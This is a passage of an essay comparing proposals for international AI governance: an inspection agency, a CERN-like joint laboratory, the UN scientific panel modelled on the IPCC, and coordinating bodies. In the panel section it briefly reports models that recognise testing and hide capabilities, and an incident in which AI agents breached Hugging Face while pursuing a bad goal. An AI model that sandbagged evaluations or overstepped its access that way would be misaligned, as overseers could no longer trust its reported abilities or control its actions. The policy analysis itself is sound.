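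The statement falls well short of creating an IAEA. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that it does not bind anyone, set up an agency or define the thresholds. The leaders did not say whether the institution would send its own inspectors or what would happen to a state that refused them. The institution's proposed role as a place to meet when a threshold is crossed is closer to the emergency function in Chesterman's design.

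Other governments brought proposals to the General Assembly that month. Regroup Playbook lists a UN convention from Türkiye, a framework convention from Singapore, global principles from Britain and a treaty on autonomous weapons from Austria. Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. Singapore's framework convention is the same kind of instrument Whitfield had proposed.

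President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who heads the institute, thought countries should not wait and wanted each of them to license AI companies, halt the most dangerous research and shut out firms that fail basic safety requirements.

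Regroup Playbook suggests borrowing from aviation instead. In 1944 more than fifty countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for international flights. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The countries never fully settled that dispute, but they agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) still maintains these technical standards, and national regulators enforce them. Pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear that a court will use the reports against them.

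An AI agency modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) could start without settling the rivalry between the United States and China, and its reporting rules would help regulators learn from accidents. But it would do little about a race between the two countries to develop AI. ICAO mostly coordinates rules that its members want to follow anyway, because airlines lose passengers when they crash and each country can refuse entry to unsafe aircraft. If two governments each think that coming second would be a disaster, each needs someone to check what the other is doing.

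### Altman's three paths

In October Altman returned to the agency idea in a meeting with OpenAI's staff. The news site The Information reported his remarks on 19 October, a date given in Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível*, on the basis of accounts from people familiar with the meeting. He described three ways in which the development of superintelligence might end:

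- An international agency modelled on the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power.
- The leading laboratories would merge or work through one organisation modelled on CERN, which would supply models to member countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- One developer would build an AI that improves itself, become far richer than its rivals and cut them off from AI chips. He named this path after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

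According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), the meeting took place in the week of 13 October and Altman appeared to favour the agency. He mentioned the last path only for completeness. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. OpenAI intended to decide within a year which path to support.

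The business magazine Inc. Russia adds that the agency would track energy use and would depend on cooperation from countries that build leading models, including China. In its account, Altman complained that there were hardly any workable proposals for limiting the speed of AI development, and told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. This puts OpenAI in the position of a team in the 2013 race model. Altman may sincerely prefer an agency, but his company will not slow down until one exists.

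OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were meanwhile preparing a smaller body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Infobae reported a planned launch in late 2026 or early 2027, but according to Inc. Russia the three companies had still not agreed on key points. Meta and Nvidia opposed it, arguing that its rules would mainly protect the largest laboratories from competition. That objection is stronger against this body than against an agency run by governments, because the companies that write the standards would also have to meet them. A private American body would also have no authority to inspect a laboratory in China.

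## Calls for a CERN for AI

An inspection agency would check the AI that companies and governments built. From 2017, other writers wanted states to build some AI together in a shared laboratory. Most of them took CERN as their model, but they disagreed about the laboratory's purpose.

### How CERN works

A large particle accelerator costs more than any university, and some countries, can afford. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost, and put its laboratory in Geneva. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits it to "pure scientific and fundamental" research on high-energy particles. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". Germans call such commitments civil clauses. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil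 Clauses* (2025) gives another example, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, which allows only peaceful uses of its results.

The member states govern CERN through a council, in which each has one vote whatever it pays. Every three years the council sets each member's share of the costs according to its average national income. If there were only three members, with incomes of €600 billion, €300 billion and €100 billion, they would pay 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget, and the two smaller states could still outvote the largest. The council can cap a state's share, or lower it if the country is poor. Most decisions need a simple majority, new programmes need two thirds, and admitting another state needs a unanimous vote.

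CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, but its members gave up little else. A state can withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security, and it can stay out of expensive programmes as long as it joins at least one basic programme. Members also have their own physics laboratories, and CERN is supposed to cooperate with these laboratories and avoid repeating their work.

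### What the proposals asked for

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had sold an AI company to Uber, called for an AI laboratory like CERN in the New York Times in July 2017. He thought that deep learning, which finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, lacked a model of how the world works. No machine could yet read reliably at the level of a sixth grader. It would have to break sentences into phrases, connect them with other knowledge and work out what the writer had left unsaid, and Marcus thought each was a lifetime's work for a university laboratory. Companies had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good, but did not say who would pay for it or run it.

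Companies have since built language models that handle texts well above a sixth-grade level, so Marcus was wrong that corporate laboratories were unlikely to produce major breakthroughs. He did not accept that such models understood what they read. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he argued that they were the wrong design because programmers could not build in a dependable rule against harmful answers. If he is right, a public laboratory would still have reliability problems to work on.

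European researchers soon took up the phrase. In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek proposed a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) in 2018 and called it the distributed "CERN for AI". They were worried about competition because American companies were investing heavily, China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and European researchers were leaving for jobs elsewhere.

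Hoos and colleagues proposed that existing laboratories form a network and agree on the main research questions together, as European physics laboratories do for CERN. A new central hub would have a large computing centre, robotics laboratories and a store of datasets open to researchers across Europe. Its scientists would all be visitors staying for a limited time. Hoos and colleagues thought that AI depended less than particle physics on a single experimental facility, so the work could be spread out more than CERN's. They also wanted closer ties with industry, and left funding to be decided later. Slusallek favoured a very open design, with data and knowledge shared freely between the partners, according to *International AI Institutions*.

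By 2021 the idea was so closely associated with Europe that *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credited Marcus with proposing a pan-European body funded equally by most EU states. His article had not asked for a pan-European body or for equal funding. The survey described the plan's status as "unclear".

In early 2019, *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues) advised a UN panel on digital cooperation to consider a UN AI Research Organisation (UNAIRO). Governments would pool funds to pay for it. It would mainly build AI for public purposes, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and, as a second priority, do basic research on AI under the safest conditions possible. Kemp and colleagues hoped it would draw talented people into cooperative work.

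A month later Fischer and Wenger (2019), of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, proposed a politically neutral hub for AI research with four functions:

- carry out basic research, including on alternatives to deep learning
- study the technical and social risks of AI
- help to develop norms and good practice for its use
- train researchers, who would take what they learned to other organisations.

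Any state could join the hub. Fischer and Wenger expected a "coalition of the willing" to start it, and thought the coalition had to include countries from several regions, because others might stay away if the hub looked like one region's bid for an advantage. Members would contribute according to their means, in money or in kind. The hub would have a cooperation agreement with the UN, as the IAEA does, and report to the General Assembly and the Security Council. They suggested Switzerland as host because it was neutral, outside the EU, and had made a point of keeping military research out of CERN. But they promised the hub's results only to its member states, whereas CERN has a duty to publish its results.

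Charlotte Stix, an AI policy researcher, preferred a decentralised European megaproject. A headquarters would oversee joint work and use its scale to supply what AI research needs more cheaply, while affiliated laboratories did most of the research. Daniel Zhang and others at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) proposed a Multilateral Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (MAIRI) for the United States and like-minded allies. Members would first agree on how to conduct research, then exchange scientists and work together on AI, including its risks and economic effects. MAIRI might also help them coordinate policy.

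### Three purposes under one name

According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a CERN for AI could supply computing power to any large project, train the most capable models, build AI for public goods such as clean energy, or study how to control AI. The proposals also differ in the problem they are meant to solve, which determines who has to join and what the laboratory can publish.

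| Purpose | Who has to join | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up with large companies | Enough states to pay for computers and researchers | Almost everything |
| Do safety research in common | The developers of the most capable models, or states that can give access to them | Methods that make AI safer, but not dangerous models or ways to misuse them |
| Replace a race with one project | Every state that might win the race | Very little |

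Marcus and CLAIRE mainly had the first purpose. UNAIRO is closest to it too, although its backers cared more about useful applications than about competing. Fischer and Wenger came nearer to the second, which became the whole aim of the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023. Fischer and Wenger also hoped to ease the race between great powers, but their hub would have left every national programme in place. The third purpose requires something like Dewey's joint project with a monopoly on hazardous AI, or the later MAGIC proposal for a single advanced AI facility. MAIRI could not have served it, because a group of American allies cannot end a race with China.

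CERN can publish all its results because nobody can do much harm with a measurement of the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory's result may be a trained model. Once the laboratory releases the model, anyone with enough computers can run it and try to remove its safeguards, and the laboratory cannot take it back.

Openness suits the first purpose best, since universities and small companies could use models they could never afford to train. But a European laboratory that published everything would also help the American and Chinese companies it was trying to catch, and they might have more computing power to exploit the results.

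Safety research needs both openness and secrecy. A cheap way to make models more reliable does the most good if every developer uses it, but a study of which attacks get past a model's safeguards also helps attackers. Ho and colleagues therefore wanted the AI Safety Project to divide sensitive information among its staff, restrict access to models and review its work internally.

Openness would defeat the third purpose. If the great powers merged their programmes and the joint laboratory published a much cheaper way to train a dangerous system, a company or state outside the agreement could use it, and the race would start again from a more advanced point. Under the MAGIC proposal, the facility would share a breakthrough only after showing that it was safe.

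CERN's ban on military work would not help much if armies can download the laboratory's models. Members could also use their right to withhold information for security reasons to run secret military AI programmes alongside the joint one. CERN is a poor precedent for a monopoly because its members never had to stop doing physics at home. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 is a much closer one.

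### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that AI research has a definite enough goal for such a project. *International AI Institutions* cites Kaushik and Korda, who argue that the Manhattan Project had a single aim, while AI safety researchers have thousands of different ideas about what they are trying to achieve. When the European Commission considered a central AI facility in 2020, some scientists doubted that one organisation could tackle all the challenges (*Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*, Times Higher Education, 2020). In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) argued that an institution's purpose is among the first things its founders must settle, and that choosing one is harder than it looks. New institutions are difficult to change, so a vague purpose at the start can constrain them for years.

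One reply is to choose a narrow goal, as Marcus did. Hoos and colleagues instead wanted the laboratories to choose the main questions together and revise them regularly. That is a workable way to run a research programme, but governments would still have to decide which of the three purposes it serves before they knew whom to invite.

Cost is a more practical objection. In 2023 LAION, a network that promotes open-source AI, called for an international facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost at least $3 billion, before buildings, electricity or staff. CERN has spent billions too, but an accelerator can serve physicists for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. Companies can pay for replacements out of sales, whereas a public laboratory would have to ask its members for more money.

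How much a public laboratory would need to spend depends on its purpose. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that matching the companies' models two years late would take about a tenth of the computing cost. Models that old may be good enough for universities and hospitals, but safety research on the newest systems would need the companies' cooperation. A project meant to replace the race between companies would have to absorb them, and their budgets would become part of its own.

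Funding alone may not attract enough researchers. ELLIS's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, an open letter from European machine-learning researchers, claimed that AI research had no shortage of funding but that outstanding researchers were extremely hard to attract. Fischer and Wenger blamed the high salaries, computing power and freedom to work on interesting problems that companies offered. A laboratory that recruited successfully could even do harm. Ho and colleagues feared that a joint safety project would pull safety researchers out of the companies building the most dangerous systems. CLAIRE's plan to host visiting researchers would have avoided some of these problems, because the visitors would have kept their posts at home. But a laboratory without permanent scientists would find it hard to train a very large model, which takes a team that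 stays together.

Any project that handles advanced models risks leaks, and every new member state adds people who could steal a model. Ho and colleagues' security measures would reduce the risk but make the laboratory less like CERN. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* likewise recommended several levels of security and an "adaptive approach to open source", so its laboratory would not have CERN's general duty to publish.

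The strongest safety objection to a CERN for AI is that it might speed up a dangerous technology. In the 2013 race model, adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely, and a joint laboratory that states add to their existing programmes is one more team. Defenders can answer that a promise to share the results lowers enmity. Whether that outweighs the risk from an extra competitor depends on who joins. A laboratory shared by the main rivals could reduce the danger, but one that a single bloc builds to beat the others probably adds to it.

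### From a shared laboratory to gigafactories

By 2023 the phrase "CERN for AI" had spread well beyond its first users. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* lists many examples of its use, from the Tony Blair Institute to a letter in the Financial Times that dismissed talk of a CERN for AI as "just rhetoric". That autumn Hoos and Irgens complained that the United States had pulled further ahead since the EU launched its AI strategy in 2020, and that Europe lacked scale and focus.

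European plans then multiplied. In March 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers suggested a "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. Their design, EDIRAS, was a distributed institute. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts it with the Centre for Future Generations' more centralised plan, which was meant to give the EU some control over advanced AI beyond regulating it. In July the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would propose a European AI Research Council to pool resources, much as CERN does. Two months later The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) reported that there were still few details.

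Most of the arguments were about competition. In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, Reddel and Pataki (2024) called for large cross-border investments so that Europe could catch up with the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) gave the laboratory a different scientific aim, to develop AI systems that people can trust. This aim keeps some of the second purpose, although the plan also presents the laboratory as a way to transform Europe's technology industry.

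At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen said that the EU wanted to "replicate the success of CERN" and announced €200 billion of investment in AI, including very large computing centres called gigafactories. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* pointed out that Switzerland might have only a limited part because it is not in the EU. Fischer and Wenger had counted Switzerland's independence from the EU as a reason to put the laboratory there.

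The gigafactories are a public-private partnership to build infrastructure. Hogan (2025) reports in *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* that experts welcomed the plan as a step forward but thought it might not be enough to make Europe a leader. CLAIRE had asked for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, together with a research programme. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes supplying computers to anyone with a large project as only the most general version of a CERN for AI.

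Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, judged that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of what Europe needed. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their alternative, a single research centre with CERN's independence and stability, long-term public funding, and staff and computers in one place. In 2018 Hoos and Irgens had wanted a scattered network with a hub that employed no permanent scientists.

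Catching up is therefore the purpose that governments have funded, though CLAIRE's founders do not recognise the result as a CERN. Safety research remains an aim in the think tanks' blueprints. The EU's plans leave American and Chinese projects untouched, so they cannot replace a race with a single project. The merger of leading laboratories that Altman described in October 2026 might do so, but it would begin with companies instead of states.

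## An IPCC for AI: from the French-Canadian panel to the UN scientific panel

Governments need some agreement about what AI can do and how dangerous it is before they build a laboratory together or let inspectors into each other's companies. The IPCC does this groundwork for climate policy. In 2018 Canada and France announced an equivalent for AI, but it became a different kind of body. The second attempt, a UN scientific panel, is the one international AI body proposed by scholars before 2023 that governments have built. It published its first report in July 2026.

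### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are almost all of the world's governments. They choose the subjects of its reports, approve the outlines and elect the scientists who lead the work. Hundreds of other scientists write the reports without pay, alongside their ordinary jobs. They review published research rather than doing new research for the IPCC, and judge how well the findings agree and how certain they are. They use fixed terms for this, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%.

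A full IPCC assessment takes six to eight years. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and addressed about 78,000 reviewer comments.

Few ministers will read thousands of pages, so the authors also draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments have to agree on every sentence of it, in a meeting that can last a week or two. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report, but they can't always stop delegates from cutting something awkward. A 2014 draft summary included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments removed them from the summary, but they stayed in the full report.

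This procedure gives negotiators an agreed set of facts. A government that has accepted a sentence in the summary cannot easily deny it at the next climate conference, so negotiators can argue instead about who should cut emissions and by how much. But the procedure also makes reports cautious and slow. Oil exporters and low-lying islands both have to accept the wording, which pushes it towards claims that neither can dispute. Even a report on the single question of 1.5°C of warming, which governments requested in December 2015, did not come out until October 2018. A climate report is still useful after three years, but by then hardly anyone still uses the systems described in a report on AI.

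### Miailhe's case and a design from Cambridge and Oxford

In December 2018, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the think tank The Future Society, argued for an intergovernmental panel on AI in *AI & Global Governance* (Miailhe 2018). He feared that the race between companies and between states would lower safety standards faster than laws could catch up. He also noted that countries disagree about how much risk to accept, citing a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC in which people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to have an AI robot perform major surgery on them.

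Miailhe thought a panel could give states a shared base of facts and benchmarks and help them find common ground despite their competition. He credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for the Paris Agreement on climate change. But the agreement came 27 years after the IPCC was founded, and global emissions were much higher by then. Agreed facts may be necessary for a treaty but far from enough.

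Miailhe also wanted an AI panel to improve on the IPCC. Critics had complained that the IPCC's terms for certainty were imprecise, that its authors' values affected how they applied those terms, and that it paid too little attention to political and cultural differences. Miailhe wanted the AI panel to be more open, with a larger role for civil society. It would also have to be stricter about "grey literature", meaning work not published in a scientific journal. In AI, this ranges from reports by national academies to articles that he regarded as fear-mongering.

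Early in 2019 Kemp and colleagues described the idea in more detail, in the same advice to a UN panel in which they proposed a UN research organisation. Their Intergovernmental Panel on AI would measure what AI systems could do across a range of mental and economic tasks, and much of its work would be forecasting the technology's progress. It would also review how organisations used algorithms to make decisions, and explore AI's effects on employment. It would publish an assessment every three years, about twice as often as the IPCC, and quick special assessments on urgent issues.

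A third proposal came from foraus, a Swiss foreign policy think tank, in October 2019. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019) urged Switzerland to support a scientific UN panel. The UN's 2026 report lists a Kevin Kohler among its drafting staff, though he may not be the same person.

### How the panel became a partnership

President Macron suggested a panel in March 2018, when he launched France's AI strategy. That December, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on AI, which Miailhe described as modelled on the IPCC. The mission the two governments gave it already differed from the IPCC's, which does not include guiding adoption. The panel was to support and guide the responsible adoption of AI, on the basis of human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth.

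Kemp and colleagues welcomed the plan but warned that the panel would need carefully designed ways to draw on experts and obtain information. If the panel succeeded, they wanted it to become "truly intergovernmental" and to cover subjects it had left out, such as weapons.

Canada and France hoped to bring the rest of the G7 into the panel, but the United States refused. American officials objected that the panel would duplicate the OECD's work on AI and that another layer of international bureaucracy could hold back innovation. The United States changed its position in May 2020, largely because of China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, argued that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of technology to restrict freedom.

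By then the project had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), had committed to the OECD's AI principles and had a secretariat at the OECD in Paris. It began work in June 2020 with fourteen countries, not including China, and the European Union as members.

These changes made the partnership possible, but they also gave up what makes the IPCC useful. A body without China could not supply facts that Washington and Beijing both accepted, and an agreement on advanced AI would need both governments. GPAI also ran projects more than it made assessments. Its experts, supported by centres in Montreal and Paris, worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. They wrote reports on many subjects but never produced a regular assessment of the state of AI for governments to approve.

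The partnership grew to 29 members, who merged it into the OECD's own AI work in July 2024 and kept the name. The Americans had complained at the start that the OECD was already doing the job. In its 2026 report, the UN panel lists the partnership, apparently under a garbled name, among venues for discussion that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

### A report without an institution

The next attempt had no organisation behind it. In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the thirty nations there commissioned a scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, led the 96 experts who wrote it. They published it as the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, in time for the summit in Paris the next month. An update followed in October, and a second edition in 2026.

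The first edition took fourteen months, with an interim version halfway through. The writers could work that quickly partly because governments did not have to approve the text line by line. They also covered only the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them, a narrower subject than Miailhe or Kemp and colleagues had in mind. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody is obliged to continue it, so each edition depends on a government willing to organise it and enough scientists willing to give their time.

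### The UN's scientific panel

The UN created a more permanent panel. An advisory body the Secretary-General convened in 2023 recommended a scientific panel the following year, and member states committed to creating one in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote that August. The resolution also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which the panel presents its report.

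More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the forty places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General drew up the list of members, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. No country or employer may have more than two members. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

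The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes three months of work after the panel's first meeting in March, including a three-day meeting in person and more than sixty meetings online. The report represents a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. The table compares the panel with the earlier design and the partnership.

| | Design by Kemp and colleagues (2019) | Global Partnership on AI (2020) | UN scientific panel (2026) |
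|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Measure and forecast AI's progress and effects, in time including weapons | Guide the responsible development and use of AI | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, except military uses |
| Members | Canada and France's panel at first, then governments generally | Fifteen at the launch and later 29, without China | Forty individuals from every region, including two each from the United States and China |
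| Independence | Left mostly open | Experts worked alongside a council of governments | Members may not take instructions from governments, and the UN does not approve the findings |
| Output | An assessment every three years, and quick special ones | Projects and reports by working groups | A report every year, and thematic briefs |

The UN panel is much closer to the 2019 design than GPAI was. It sits inside the UN, reports on a fixed schedule and can write short briefs between reports. Ressa's election also gives civil society the sort of place Miailhe wanted it to have. These similarities do not show that the UN followed either design, since the IPCC was an obvious model for everybody. The panel's remit to be relevant to policy without prescribing it comes almost word for word from the IPCC's motto.

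The UN panel lacks two features of the earlier designs. Kemp and colleagues wanted a panel that would deal with weapons, but the resolution excludes all military matters, including the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns armed forces. The designs also assumed that governments would be members, as they are in the IPCC. Governments appoint the UN panel's scientists but have no say over its text.

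The panel has not solved Miailhe's problem with grey literature either. It cites preprints, company announcements and newspaper stories alongside journal articles. It had little choice, because much of what anyone knows about the newest systems has never appeared in a journal.

### Was it too early for a panel?

Huw Roberts, whose argument appears in *International AI Institutions*, objected to the timing of an IPCC for AI. He pointed out that governments formalised the IPCC after almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and that scientists agreed much less about some of the risks of AI. GPAI is some evidence for his view, since it had no such assessments to build on and never became an assessor. The UN panel could build on the *International AI Safety Report*, which its members cite repeatedly and which Bengio, who has led the panel, also led. But that gave it only about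 two years of preparation, so Roberts may still turn out to be right about the quality of the consensus.

AI is also harder to measure than the climate. Climate scientists have long temperature records and well-understood physics. AI researchers mostly have tests, and the panel lists several ways they fail. A model may have seen the answers during training. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and might then hide what they can do. Evidence about AI's effects on society is also thin and comes mainly from rich, English-speaking countries. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages.

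The panel reported the disagreements and listed the questions on which it could draw no confident conclusion, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how far it helps terrorists to make biological weapons. On the control of AI, it agreed only that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, which scientists can accept even if they disagree about the odds of a catastrophe. At the UN in September, Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", a question on which he said experts still disagreed, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

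A government can't learn from such statements how likely a disaster is or which rule would prevent it. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act now have too little evidence but may get it too late if they wait. Even if a panel describes this dilemma accurately, officials may still face the same decision.

The most serious objection to an IPCC for AI is that companies hold the evidence. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers on digital technologies, unlike climate scientists, often cannot get the data. They wanted a panel with enough leverage to persuade companies to share it. The UN panel has confirmed the problem but lacks that leverage. It reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the results developers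 choose to share. Under the resolution, the panel is to analyse "existing research" and has no right to demand anything from a company. The IPCC has no such right either, but it rarely needs one because climate scientists can usually get the data.

The panel's response to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed how much a panel can do within these limits. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the panel published its first thematic brief, on this case, on 21 September. The brief took about two months, far less than any IPCC special report, and was very much the kind of quick assessment Kemp and colleagues had in mind. The panel concluded that, for the first time outside a laboratory, an AI had a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. But the brief came after the breach, and after OpenAI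 and outside investigators had published their own accounts.

### Scientific independence and political support

Ho and colleagues, who proposed a Commission on Frontier AI with a similar purpose in 2023, feared that politics would get in the way of consensus. This has happened, though mostly outside the panel. The General Assembly approved the forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted an American diplomat as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Her first objection applies better to an inspectorate than to a panel that sets no rules, but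 it matters that the country where most of the leading companies are based does not want the panel's advice.

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists are credible only if they are free of political influence. He says a body that gets the balance wrong loses its authority.

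At the IPCC, scientists write the reports and governments approve the summaries. The UN panel skips government approval. This allowed it to produce a report in three months, and neither the US nor China could strike out an awkward sentence about its own companies. But because no government has accepted the findings, any of them can ignore the report at the next negotiation without contradicting itself. AI changes so quickly that speed probably matters more than government approval for now. If states start to negotiate a treaty on advanced AI, they may need something closer to the IPCC's slow procedure, at least for the few facts on which the treaty would depend.

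Members who are independent of governments can also have ties to the AI industry. Joëlle Barral, a member of the panel, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest at their nomination and afterwards, but it does not say which conflicts would disqualify them. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A panel that assesses AI needs people who know the leading systems from the inside, and most of them work or have worked for the companies that build those systems. If the disclosures are complete and public, readers can judge these ties for themselves.

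The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact the same year and may then decide whether the panel continues.

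## One organisation or many: the debate over a central AI body

An inspection agency, a shared laboratory and a scientific panel would each do one job. Governments could give all these jobs to one organisation, as they nearly do with trade, or spread them across many, as they do with the environment. Scholars began to debate this choice around 2018, when companies, universities and UN agencies were all writing their own AI principles and nobody was responsible for coordinating them.

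### An International Artificial Intelligence Organisation

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, extended their 2018 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation (IAIO), a name that Robert Trager and co-authors gave to a different design in 2023. The 2020 paper starts from conflicts between national rules. If one country requires a company to keep the medical records it used to train a diagnostic system, so that officials can check it for bias, and another requires the company to delete them, the company cannot obey both. Neither government has much power over the effects of its rules abroad, or much reason to care about them. Governments can hardly withdraw laws they have passed without political damage, so Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted them to coordinate before writing their own.

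They then asked how formal the organisation should be and weighed six trade-offs:

- binding commitments or flexible ones
- handing authority to a central body or keeping it at home
- sharing information or guarding it
- low costs later or low costs at the start
- a large administration or a small one
- managing routine problems or uncertain ones

Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought states would probably need powerful oversight in the end, because breaches of AI rules would be hard to detect and tempting to commit. But they expected states to reject it in the short term, because AI affects national security and nobody could say which problems the organisation would face. A treaty would also take years, while unregulated systems were already in use. They therefore wanted the IAIO to begin informally, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. It might later become more formal, as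 the GATT did when it turned into the WTO, or stay informal, like the Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors coordinate their rules.

A neutral country would host the IAIO, to limit political conflict and help members trust one another.

By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith no longer insisted on a new body. The OECD, UNESCO, a roundtable in Dubai and the Global Partnership on AI had all started work, and another institution would be counterproductive if one of these could do the job. But the OECD did not represent the whole world, UNESCO was working only on ethics, the roundtable was mainly meant to help the United Arab Emirates with its own strategy, and the partnership had barely settled its structure. Erdélyi and Goldsmith did not choose between them, but they stressed three requirements for whichever body took the lead. It should be an intergovernmental organisation, so that it would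 influence national policies and could become more formal later. It should involve many disciplines, companies, researchers and other interested groups, because governments lack the expertise to regulate AI alone. Its structure should also reflect the interests and relative power of everyone concerned, so that they would accept it as legitimate.

### Coordinating committees

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wanted something lighter. Their 2015 article *Coordinating Technology Governance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposed "governance coordinating committees", at first for the United States. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, extended the idea to an international committee with regional partners. They compared it to an orchestra's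 conductor, who plays no instrument. The committee would collect every significant AI rule and proposal, look for gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems, score existing programmes, and bring people together to negotiate solutions.

The committee could not punish anyone, so Wallach and Marchant looked for others who could. The US Federal Trade Commission already treats a company that breaks its own published promises as deceiving consumers. If AI companies signed a code of conduct, the commission could act against those that ignored it. Insurers could refuse cover to companies without a risk programme, as some do with nanotechnology, and governments could buy only from companies that meet a standard. These methods work on businesses that need customers and insurance. They would have little effect on a military laboratory, and a company can avoid Federal Trade Commission action of this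 kind by making no promises. Wallach and Marchant also left open who would pay for the committee and who would hire its staff.

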